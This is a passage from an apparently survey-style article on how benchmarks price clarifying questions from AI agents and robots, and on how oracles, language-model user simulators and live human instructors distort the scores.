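If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, the chance falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and to 10% after two, so at some point the robot should stop searching and ask. But if the robot also has to wash the plates, it may do better to ask at once, because the person can answer while it works. A robot with nothing else to do gains less from an early question, even if it is just as uncertain.

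Wang and colleagues also show that when several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the waiting questions. In 864 simulated cases, the average cost of their method for coordinating the agents was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumes that probabilities such as $p$ and $\alpha$ are known.

The stakes are the hardest values to set. Dong and colleagues chose 1 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis, and the loss of 0.5 for a wrong row of blocks is equally arbitrary. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not extend their model to the second experiment because they saw no obvious common unit for wasted time and a broken door. A designer can at least start from the cost of a question, $c$, and work out how bad a mistake must be to justify asking. With a loss of $L$ for a wrong row, the follower should ask if $c < 0.4(1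 + L)$, so a question that costs 0.5 is worth asking whenever $L$ is above 0.25. Judging whether a mistake is worse than that is often easier than putting an exact number on it.

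## How should a benchmark charge for questions?

The penalty for asking a question can decide which of two agents ranks first in a benchmark. Suppose one agent asks three questions in every episode and succeeds in 90% of them, while another never asks and succeeds in 60%. If the benchmark deducts $c$ for each question, the first agent scores $0.9 - 3c$ and the second scores 0.6. The first agent is ahead when $c$ is below 0.1 and behind when $c$ is higher.

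Other ways of charging can also put either agent first:

| Rule | Agent that asks | Silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Subtract 0.05 per question | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Subtract 0.15 per question | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Each question takes 10% off the value of a success | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Each question takes 20% off the value of a success | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Reach 80% success with as few questions as possible | Three questions | Misses the target |
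| Reach 50% success with as few questions as possible | Three questions | No questions |

A fixed budget, like the limited help requests in VNLA, is the simplest rule. Questions within the budget carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to leave any unused, and after that it can't ask another, however much the answer would help. With a budget of three, the two agents score 0.9 and 0.6. With a budget of two, the first agent's score is unknown, because the example doesn't show how much its third question contributed.

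A flat deduction, as in DialFRED's reward, applies to every question, whether or not the episode succeeds. A percentage discount applies only to successes, so an agent that is bound to fail can ask twenty questions without penalty. The discount also takes fewer points from weak agents. A 10% discount lowers a success rate of 90% by 9 points, but a rate of 20% by only 2.

### A price for each type of question

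Zhao and colleagues use a percentage discount that depends on what the agent asks. In their searches for one laptop among several, an oracle answers four types of question:

| Question about | Penalty | What is left of a success after one question |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the target | 0.182 | 83% |
| Room or region | 0.162 | 85% |
| Direction or route | 0.240 | 79% |
| Whether a visible object is the target | 0.103 | 90% |

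The score for episode $e$ is

$$\text{WSR}_e = \mathbf{1}\{d_e \le \tau\}\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N_e} w_i\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the agent's final distance from the target, $d_e$, is within the radius $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The agent asked $N_e$ questions, and $w_i$ is the penalty for question $i$. The weighted success rate is the average over all episodes.

Suppose the agent asks which room the laptop is in and hears "the study". It walks there, sees a laptop, asks whether this is the one, hears "yes", and stops a metre away. It scores $\exp(-(0.162 + 0.103)) = 0.77$. If it had also asked for directions once, it would have scored 0.60.

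The penalties come from texts that people wrote for five earlier navigation datasets, including CVDN. Zhao and colleagues took 3,677 texts from each, 18,385 in all. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked which of 17 kinds of clue each text contained, such as a colour, a room name or a turn. It rated the importance of each clue from 0 to 1, judged whether the clue would reduce uncertainty by a low, medium or high amount, and ranked the clues in each text. The researchers then calculated the usefulness of each kind of clue $c$:

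$$U_c = \lambda_1 \bar{s}_c + \lambda_2 h_c + \lambda_3 r_c$$

Here $\bar{s}_c$ is the clue's average importance, $h_c$ is the share of its mentions rated "high", and $r_c$ is the share of texts in which it ranked first. The paper assigns each kind of clue to one of the four question types, averages the usefulness within each type, with frequent clues counting more, and rescales the four averages into penalties. It doesn't state the three weights $\lambda$ or the range of the rescaling, so readers can't recalculate the penalties from the published statistics.

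The averaging hides large differences. Within the appearance type, the model rated 90% of clues to the target's identity high but only 13% of colours, yet asking about either carries the same penalty of 0.182. The penalty for a confirmation is based on a single kind of clue, phrases that set one object apart from similar ones, which are quite different from a "yes" or "no" about an object in view.

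Zhao and colleagues tested several agents on 500 searches, all with the same language model. Their own agent, TANDEM, decides at each step whether to ask, move or stop, on the basis of eight camera views, its notes on the places it has seen, and earlier answers. A second call to the model picks a spot to walk to, and an ordinary program does the walking. GTA is an earlier navigation agent that they adapted to the benchmark. With a radius of 1.5 metres, the results included:

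| Agent | Questions per search | Success rate | Weighted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, unrestricted questions | 8.25 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| GTA, cost-aware rules | 3.44 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
| TANDEM, cost-aware rules | 3.57 | 35.3 | 21.4 |
| TANDEM, no questions | 0 | 20.0 | 14.2 |

Unrestricted GTA has a higher success rate than the silent TANDEM, but its weighted score is less than half of TANDEM's. These are different agents, so comparing them reveals little about asking in general. Comparing the two versions of GTA is more informative. GTA asked 4.8 fewer questions per search under the cost-aware rules than when unrestricted, and its success rate fell by only 0.7 points, or three or four searches out of 500. Most of the extra questions therefore did almost nothing to improve its success, which a success rate alone wouldn't show.

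The silent TANDEM has a weighted score of 14.2, although an agent that asks nothing should keep its full success rate of 20.0. The appendix repeats this rule and doesn't explain the lower score. Zhao and colleagues may have applied a penalty for the full description of the target that the silent agent receives at the start. One appearance question and one region question carry a combined penalty of 0.344, and $20.0 \times \exp(-0.344) = 14.2$. The match is less exact with a radius of three metres, where the same penalty would give 34.9 and the paper reports 34.2.

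Such a charge would be reasonable, because the other agents must ask for facts that the silent agent gets at the start. But it greatly affects the comparison. Without it, the silent TANDEM would score 20.0, close to the 21.4 of the version that asks, and with a radius of three metres it would be ahead, with 49.2 against 40.8.

It is also doubtful how much TANDEM weighs the penalties for questions. According to the main text, the agent sees the relative penalties, but the prompt in the appendix leaves them out and gives only the number of questions left, along with fixed advice on what to ask. The advice is to ask about appearance or region by the second step, and about both by the fifth, unless the agent already knows the answers. After that, it recommends route and confirmation questions. TANDEM asked 2.3 questions in easy searches and 5.3 in hard ones, mainly because its confirmation questions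 rose from 0.05 to 2.6 per search. More confirmation is sensible in hard searches, which tend to have more similar objects, but the fixed advice could have produced the same pattern without any penalties.

### What a question costs the person

The four penalties measure how much an answer reveals. Zhao and colleagues want the score to reflect how well an agent navigates alone, and for that purpose directions should carry the largest penalty. An instructor at home would care more about how much trouble the questions cause. Saying "It's in the study" takes two seconds. To confirm that the robot has found the right laptop, the person may have to put down a book and look at a camera picture, yet this type of question carries the smallest penalty. Ten confirmations are penalized about as much as four requests for directions (1.03 against 0.96), but they interrupt the person ten times instead of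 four.

Charging by information also makes it harder for an agent to find a question worth asking, because the types of question with the most useful answers on average carry the highest charges. An agent gains mainly when an answer helps more in the current house than answers to that type of question usually do.

Wang and colleagues, whose October 2026 model has several software agents sharing one person, split the cost of asking into parts. The agents try to minimize the expected value of

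$$\sum_i \left( w_i C_i + c_i N_i^S + \kappa_i N_i^Q \right) + \eta N^H$$

For task $i$, $C_i$ is the number of periods until the task is finished, and $w_i$ is the penalty for each period. $N_i^S$ is the number of times the agent itself searches for the missing information, and $c_i$ is the penalty for each search. $N_i^Q$ is the number of questions the agent submits, and $\kappa_i$ is the penalty for the interruption when the person is notified. $N^H$ is the number of answers the person gives, and $\eta$ is the penalty for each answer.

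Take again the household robot that needs to know how many guests are coming. Suppose, for illustration, that a notification costs 1, an answer 2, a search 0.5, and each period of delay 1. If the person answers at once, the total is 3. If the robot finds the number in the family's messages before the person looks up, it can withdraw the question, and the total is 1.5. If the person is busy for four periods and the robot has nothing else to do, the total is 7. If the robot can wash plates in the meantime, the wait adds nothing and the total is 3. A benchmark that only counts questions would record one question in each case.

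Most of these differences disappear in the usual benchmark, where a single agent talks to an oracle that answers immediately. When several agents need the same person, answering one question makes the others wait, so a fixed penalty per question type can't be right for all of them. But Wang and colleagues also assume their penalties instead of measuring them. A benchmark designer could set penalties in seconds by timing how long people take to answer each type of question and return to what they were doing.

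### Training with a price

The penalty for asking matters even more when an agent learns from it. In 2022, *Ask4Help* introduced a separate policy that lets an existing agent ask an expert for help without being retrained. The policy learns to balance success against the amount of help.

*ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) penalizes questions, walking and memory lookups on the same scale. The agent must find one object, such as a particular mug, among two to five of the same kind. The penalty is 1.0 per unit of distance walked and 0.01 per memory lookup. It is 0.5 for the first question, 0.6 for the second and 0.7 for the third, because people get tired of answering. The agent learns first by imitating example searches and then by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for success or −0.1 for failure, minus all penalties.

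Reinforcement learning cut the average cost of a successful search from 2.3 to 1.6, while the success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agent consulted its memory more and walked less. A much larger model without this training succeeded about as often (60.0%), but with an average cost of 3.3 per successful search.

The published penalties look too large for this reward. An average successful search incurs penalties of 1.6 and earns a reward of 1, for a total of −0.6, while an agent that gives up at once gets a better score of −0.1. Yet the trained agent evidently didn't learn to give up. This may be because training also penalizes large departures from the agent that had learned by imitation, or because the researchers scaled the published penalties in a way they don't describe.

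When Zhou and colleagues removed the option to ask, success dropped to 10.5%. The average cost of a successful search was 1.0, the lowest in the study, so ranking by cost alone would have put the agent that couldn't ask first. The drop probably overstates the value of asking. There were at most five candidates, so an agent that found them all and picked one at random would be right at least 20% of the time. The agent that couldn't ask must have had other problems, perhaps because its training examples had taught it to rely on answers.

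The study's main score multiplies the success rate by $2/\max(\text{cost}, 2)$. Only successful searches count towards the cost, so questions in failed searches don't lower the score. The same is true of the weighted success rate. The trained agent scored higher than the others at every combination of costs the researchers tested.

A penalty for asking questions can also be too small to have much effect. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot on a task called Ask-to-Act. In a home with several cups, for example, a person says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", and the robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the cup's appearance, location or size. For each task, a language model with full knowledge of the scene worked out in advance which questions would identify the cup and the minimum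 number the robot needed, $K$.

In Ask-to-Act, the robot receives a reward of 10 for success, 2.5 for each intermediate step such as picking up the right cup, and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It loses 0.01 per time step and 0.05 for each question beyond its budget, which is normally $K$. An extra question therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by slightly more than half a percentage point. DialFRED's reward has the same deduction of 0.05, but adds only 1 for success. In homes it had not seen, the robot trained in Ask-to-Act succeeded in 89.8% of tasks and asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary.

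Necessary questions would still have been worth asking if the deduction had been much larger. If two cups are equally likely to be the right one, one question raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, which is worth 5 points, a hundred times the deduction. An ideal agent should behave the same way under any deduction between the value of a superfluous question and that of a necessary one. The exact deduction probably matters more for real agents, because they learn from noisy experience.

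On its own, the option to ask questions barely raised the robot's success rate. Without it, the robot succeeded in 33.7% of tasks, slightly less than a program that picked a cup at random and moved it perfectly (37.3%). When the robot could ask but wasn't rewarded for useful questions, it succeeded in 34.9% and asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary. It had evidently not learned which questions to ask, and changing the penalty for asking wouldn't have taught it.

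Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained separate robots that could ask one, two or four questions beyond the minimum without penalty. Robots with a larger allowance asked more questions and succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that users could choose the allowance, since some people would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions.

For evaluation they use a much steeper price. A successful episode scores

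$$\frac{1}{1 + |q_{\text{rel}} - K| + q_{\text{irr}}}$$

where $q_{\text{rel}}$ is the number of relevant questions and $q_{\text{irr}}$ the number of irrelevant ones. A single unnecessary question halves the score, although in training it costs only 0.05 out of more than 10. Asking too little also lowers the score. If the robot needs two answers but picks the right cup without asking, it gets only 1/3, so this is one of the few scores in the field that penalize a lucky guess.

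The published values warrant some caution. Every task requires at least one question, so a robot that never asks can score at most half its success rate. The silent robot succeeded in 33.7% of tasks, which would limit its score to about 16.9, but the paper reports 25.7.

### A target for success

A designer can set a target success rate and compare how much help agents need to reach it, instead of choosing a penalty for each question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for robots that plan with a language model, using a method called KnowNo. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo then selects the steps that are plausible enough to consider.

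It does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable probabilities into a guarantee. The researchers collect 400 practice scenarios where they know the right step, and record the probability the model gave that step. For a target of 85%, they choose a threshold that the right step's probability reached in at least 85% of the scenarios (slightly more in practice, in case the sample is unrepresentative). In a new scenario, the robot keeps every step above the threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

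Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.1, it would use the plastic bowl without asking. A higher target lowers the threshold, so more options exceed it and the robot asks more often.

Ren and colleagues tested this with a mobile robot in an office kitchen and a target success rate of 85%. The robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler rule, it chose the right plan equally often but asked for help in 81%. When the target is fixed, a weaker model raises the help rate. With GPT-3.5 in place of the original language model, the robot still chose the right plan in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%.

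The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The robot completed the whole task in only 76% of trials because its movements sometimes failed. The guarantee also depends on new scenarios resembling the practice ones and on the person always answering correctly. All errors have equal weight, so placing a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts as much toward the permitted 15% as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

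*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a successor to KnowNo and reports separately how often the robot asks when a command is ambiguous, when it is clear, and when the robot can't carry it out. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts their outcomes. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes fit the command. If several different outcomes fit, the robot asks a question. If none fits, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the demonstration.

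With a target of 85%, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous commands by 15 percentage points over a version that always acted on the model's first choice. Each test had only 20 such commands, so the gain was three trials.

Yuan and colleagues also combine both kinds of help in one measure of effort, the share of time steps in which a person intervenes. They count a question as one step because they consider answering easier than guiding the arm. When the robot had to put a cup into a bin, the measure was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. When it had to insert a block into a hole, the figures were 0.05 and 0.06. The difference on the block task is so small that it might disappear if a question counted as several steps. A benchmark with a success target therefore still has to decide how much a question should count when people also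 help in other ways.

### Success plotted against questions

Agents may rank differently at different targets, so Ren and colleagues varied the permitted error rate from 25% to 1% in simulated tasks and plotted success against the share of trials in which the robot asked. KnowNo needed less help than the simpler rule to reach the same success, up to 24% less at some success levels when the commands were most ambiguous. Another method, which ran the language model with 20 different prompts, did well with little help but then stopped improving, which a test with a single target could have missed. Sometimes none of the 20 runs picked the right option, so the robot never offered it to the person.

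A curve like this lets readers choose the penalty for each question. On a plot with questions on the horizontal axis, the two agents from the start of this section lie at (3, 0.9) and (0, 0.6). The line between them rises by 0.1 per question, so the agents tie when the penalty is 0.1 per question.

The plot also shows when a third agent would score best. An agent that asks one question and succeeds in 75% of episodes has the best score at any price between 0.075 and 0.15. If it succeeds in only 65%, it isn't the best at any price. That is below the 70% success rate from using the three-question agent in a random third of episodes and the silent agent in the rest, which also takes one question on average.

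To draw the curve, researchers need an agent they can make more or less ready to ask. A model that outputs only "certain" or "uncertain" gives a single point. The horizontal axis also treats all questions alike, unless the researchers report each type separately. Zhao and colleagues publish the number of questions of each type, so readers can estimate how their agents would rank under other penalties. With a flat penalty per question and a radius of 1.5 metres, TANDEM does better with questions than without them up to a penalty of about 0.043, if the description at the start carries no penalty.

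## Does the one who answers distort the score?

The reply can make an agent fail after a good question or give it everything it needs after a poor one. In the DialFRED benchmark, the oracle answers a question about where the floor lamp is by saying that it is to the agent's front right, while a crowd worker said that it was in the corner of the room by the window. An agent can follow the oracle's reply just by turning, but it has to find the window to use the worker's. Gao and colleagues gave the oracle fixed templates because these can be easier for an agent to understand, so success with the oracle may overstate how well the agent would do with a person.

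Each kind of answerer brings its own error:

| Who answers | Example | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in a recording | CVDN, TEACh | The answer fits only the original question and situation |
| A program with templates | DialFRED | It can't answer questions nobody foresaw |
| A program that knows the shortest path | VNLA | It gives directions whatever the agent needed to know |
| A language model | ADAPT | It is too patient and well informed, and results vary with the model |
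| A live person | IGLU's live evaluation | People differ, and testing enough of them is expensive |

### Recordings, templates and shortest paths

Suppose a human follower in CVDN stood on a landing, asked whether to turn left, and was told "yes". If an agent instead stops in the hall below and asks which of three plants is the right one, CVDN has no recorded reply to that question, and the recorded "yes" would not answer it.

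A template program can reply immediately, but only with the facts its designers chose. DialFRED's oracle works out an object's colour from the image's pixels and takes its material from the simulator's data. It describes one knife as silver and made of metal, which would fit most kitchen knives. The worker who described the same knife also mentioned that it was long. The oracle also can't describe objects that are irrelevant to the task, though a person could easily do so, and the answer might help an agent that has confused two objects.

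Agents adapt to limits on what the oracle will answer. When Gao and colleagues had the oracle withhold half of its answers about appearance, the retrained agent asked 0.40 questions per task instead of 0.71, and 92% of those questions were about location. When the oracle withheld half of its answers about direction, the share of questions about appearance rose from 14% to 45%. The tasks didn't change, so the mix of questions partly reflects what the oracle will answer rather than what the agent needs to know.

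Zhao and colleagues point out that in much of the early work on navigation, the oracle returned the best next move or described part of the route. Such answers reveal the route even if the agent asks only when it is uncertain. They also depend on the agent's exact position, which a person in another room wouldn't know. DialNav's agents did worse when the guide had to estimate their position.

### Keeping answers narrow

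Zhao and colleagues tried to stop answers from revealing more than the agent had asked for. Their oracle is a language model that follows a separate rule for each type of question:

| Question about | What the oracle draws on | Limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A description based on a picture of the target | It may not name the room or the route |
| Room or region | A map of rooms and objects | It may not add details of appearance |
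| Direction or route | Views along the first 4 m of the shortest path, and a map of open space | It may not give coordinates, distances, compass headings or an exact list of moves |
| Whether a visible object is the target | The current view and a geometric check | "Yes" only if the object is the target, is visible in front of the agent and is within 3 m |

The rules also keep the penalties meaningful. If the oracle could add "in the study" to a description of the laptop, the agent would learn the room without being penalized for it. Its penalty would be 0.182 instead of 0.344, and a success would be worth 0.83 instead of 0.71.

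The three-metre limit on confirmations stops an agent from standing in a doorway and asking about every laptop in sight. The answer also applies to the particular object the agent asked about, whereas "yes" in VL-LN Bench means only that the target is somewhere in view nearby. But the limit can mislead an agent that asks about the right laptop from four metres away, because the oracle gives a negative answer and the agent may then rule that laptop out. An oracle could avoid this by replying "too far away to say" about every object beyond three metres, target or not.

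The agent still gets some information it didn't ask for. The appearance descriptions leave out room names but include nearby objects, and a kettle next to a toaster is probably in a kitchen. One route answer in the paper sends the agent past the dining area to a room with a desk at the end of the hallway, so it describes the target's room as well as the way there. The prompt in the appendix also indicates that, after a route answer, the control program keeps reporting whether the agent is making progress and whether it is close enough to stop. The agent is penalized for the question but apparently not for these reports.

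The oracle's knowledge is also better than a person's. To imitate imperfect memory, each episode comes with a deliberately faulty hint, based where possible on the position of a similar object. But the published prompt for the oracle has no field for this hint, so its answers seem to be based only on correct information.

Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with human answerers. A person asked about a laptop might well say "the silver one in the study", but under the benchmark's rules an agent needs two questions to learn that much. Narrow answers make the score easier to interpret but make the conversation less like one at home.

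### Language models as instructors

A user simulator can respond to unforeseen questions, however the agent words them, but it has only the information in its script. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one to test REVOIR, their method for asking only when an answer should help enough to justify the question, on ambiguous factual questions. The simulator must answer in one sentence from its background notes, or reply "That is irrelevant" if the notes don't contain the answer.

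Suppose a household simulator followed the same rule, and its only note was that the instructor wants soup in the blue bowl. A follower might sensibly ask whether the bowl can go in the microwave. Because the note doesn't cover this, the simulator would answer that it is irrelevant, which could mislead the follower into thinking the bowl is safe. A person would probably know the answer or look at the bowl.

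Simulators also tend to be easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for airlines and shops. The agent was the same throughout, and it succeeded more often with the simulators. They were more cooperative than the people, gave complete information earlier and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting.

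The customer who answers the agent's questions can hide both under-asking and over-asking. If the customer's first message already contains the order number, size and colour, an agent that never asks loses no points. If the customer never gets annoyed, an agent that asks ten needless questions loses no points either.

Replacing the model behind the simulator changes the result. Zhou and colleagues divided the tasks into five groups by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rate with a simulator and its success rate with people. The gap was 9.6 percentage points with GPT-4o, 17.2 with GPT-5.1 and 22.0 with HumanLike-7B, a small model trained to behave like a person. Separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so part of each gap is ordinary variation. Outside the GPT family, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. All of these models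 are now old, and current ones may have different gaps.

The study also compared how simulators and people behave, using a similarity score from 0 to 100. If a simulator does something at rate $M$ and people do it at rate $H$, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, if people express uncertainty in 10% of their messages, a simulator scores 67 whether it does so in 5% or 20% of its own. The score therefore measures the size of a difference but not its direction. On clarification, which covers how users express uncertainty and seek information, GPT-5-mini scored 83.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.6. Groups of people compared with each other scored 88.0.

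The answerer can even affect how often an agent asks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents asked questions in 51.8% of their turns with simulated users and 56.3% of their turns with people. These figures count every question, needed or not, so they don't show which group the agents questioned more sensibly. The simulated users also asked about twice as many questions as people did (18.8% of turns against 9.8%) and were about twice as likely to use polite words like "please" and "thank you". *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between simulated and human users. All three studies concern text conversations, and no embodied benchmark seems to have made a similar comparison for its clarifying questions.

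One partial remedy is to test each agent with several kinds of user. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, gives its simulator a detailed list of requirements that people have checked. It also has three personas, based on records of real users, that differ in how they express their needs, disclose information and change their minds. A household benchmark could report a separate score for each persona, because an average could hide that an agent does well with a talkative instructor and badly with a terse one.

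### Checking a simulator against people

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulator with nine annotators from a university. Each annotator read finished conversations, along with a note of what the user had meant, and decided whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them. The researchers then compared these verdicts with the simulator's:

| | Simulator accepted | Simulator rejected |
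|---|---|---|
| People satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| People not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

The simulator's verdicts agreed with people's in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. People accepted 74 of the answers, so a simulator that accepted everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

Annotators agreed with 64 of the simulator's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections (44%, 95% confidence interval 25% to 66%). In six of the ten rejections they disagreed with, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The simulator may have checked the notes more carefully than the annotators did. Real users might also accept such answers and end some conversations sooner, in which case REVOIR's published correction counts are somewhat too high.

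This test covered only the decision to accept or reject an answer. The annotators did not reply to any clarifying questions, so it is still unknown whether the simulator's replies resemble a person's. Those replies determine how much an agent gains by asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested several methods with a user who brushed off a fifth of the requests for clarification. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the best answers with both language models. When corrections were possible, REVOIR with the smaller model came within 0.004 points of the version that maximizes information gain and asked about half as many questions. The researchers then raised the share of brush-offs in steps to 90% for the smaller model. REVOIR and the information-gain version held up, while the answers of agents that relied on ordinary prompting got noticeably worse.

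Random brush-offs are a mild form of inattention, because asking again usually works. If the instructor ignores one question in five, the follower that gives blue a probability of 0.6 can raise its chance of success to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$ by asking once. If the follower can ask once more after a brush-off, its chance rises to $0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.6 = 0.984$, almost as good as with a perfect instructor. But a person who has said "Just go with your best guess" is unlikely to welcome the same question again. A harder test would make brush-offs more likely with each question.

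### Live instructors in IGLU

IGLU's organisers tested three of its building agents with live people. Mohanty and colleagues built a platform called Greenlands, which connects an agent to a Minecraft server. A crowd worker acting as the instructor sees the target structure and types an instruction. The agent then acts until it decides it has finished or runs out of steps. The two take turns until the worker declares the structure complete or gives up.

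In each of 45 comparisons, a worker played the same task with two agents, in random order and without knowing which agent was which, and then had to say which one was better:

| Agent | Offline F1 | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 | 54% |

Brain Agent came first in both the workers' evaluation and the offline ranking, so Mohanty and colleagues see a rough match between the two. But the workers preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus by 9 to 6, while the offline ranking put MHB-Pegasus ahead.

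Forty-five comparisons are too few to rank the agents reliably, because each pair was compared only 13 to 17 times. Brain Agent beat MHB-Pegasus by 10 to 7. If the workers had chosen by tossing a coin, Brain Agent would have done at least that well 31% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate against MHB-Pegasus is about 36% to 78%. If workers prefer Brain Agent 59% of the time, the organisers would need about 250 comparisons of these two agents for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The workers also couldn't declare a tie, so those who found both agents equally bad still had to pick one.

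The workers' comments are more informative than their votes. Mohanty and colleagues report that none of the agents completed the tasks. Workers complained that agents ignored commands, put blocks in the wrong place or used the wrong colour. Agents often made a sensible start and then acted at random or stopped responding. One worker got the three blue blocks they had asked for, but the row ran the wrong way. When the worker tried to get this fixed, Brain Agent began placing and destroying blocks at random.

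The offline F1 would count the misplaced blocks but wouldn't show that the agent couldn't handle a correction. Offline instructions are set before the agent acts, so they never refer to its mistakes. Live instructors do refer to them, and Mohanty and colleagues found that people tend to be especially specific when they correct an agent.

The live test still provides no evidence about clarifying questions. In the published description of a turn, the agent only moves and changes blocks, as in the building track of the competition. A worker could point out a wrong colour afterwards, but the agent could not ask about the colour first. But Greenlands passes chat messages between the game server and the agent program, so the organisers could probably adapt it for an agent that asks questions.
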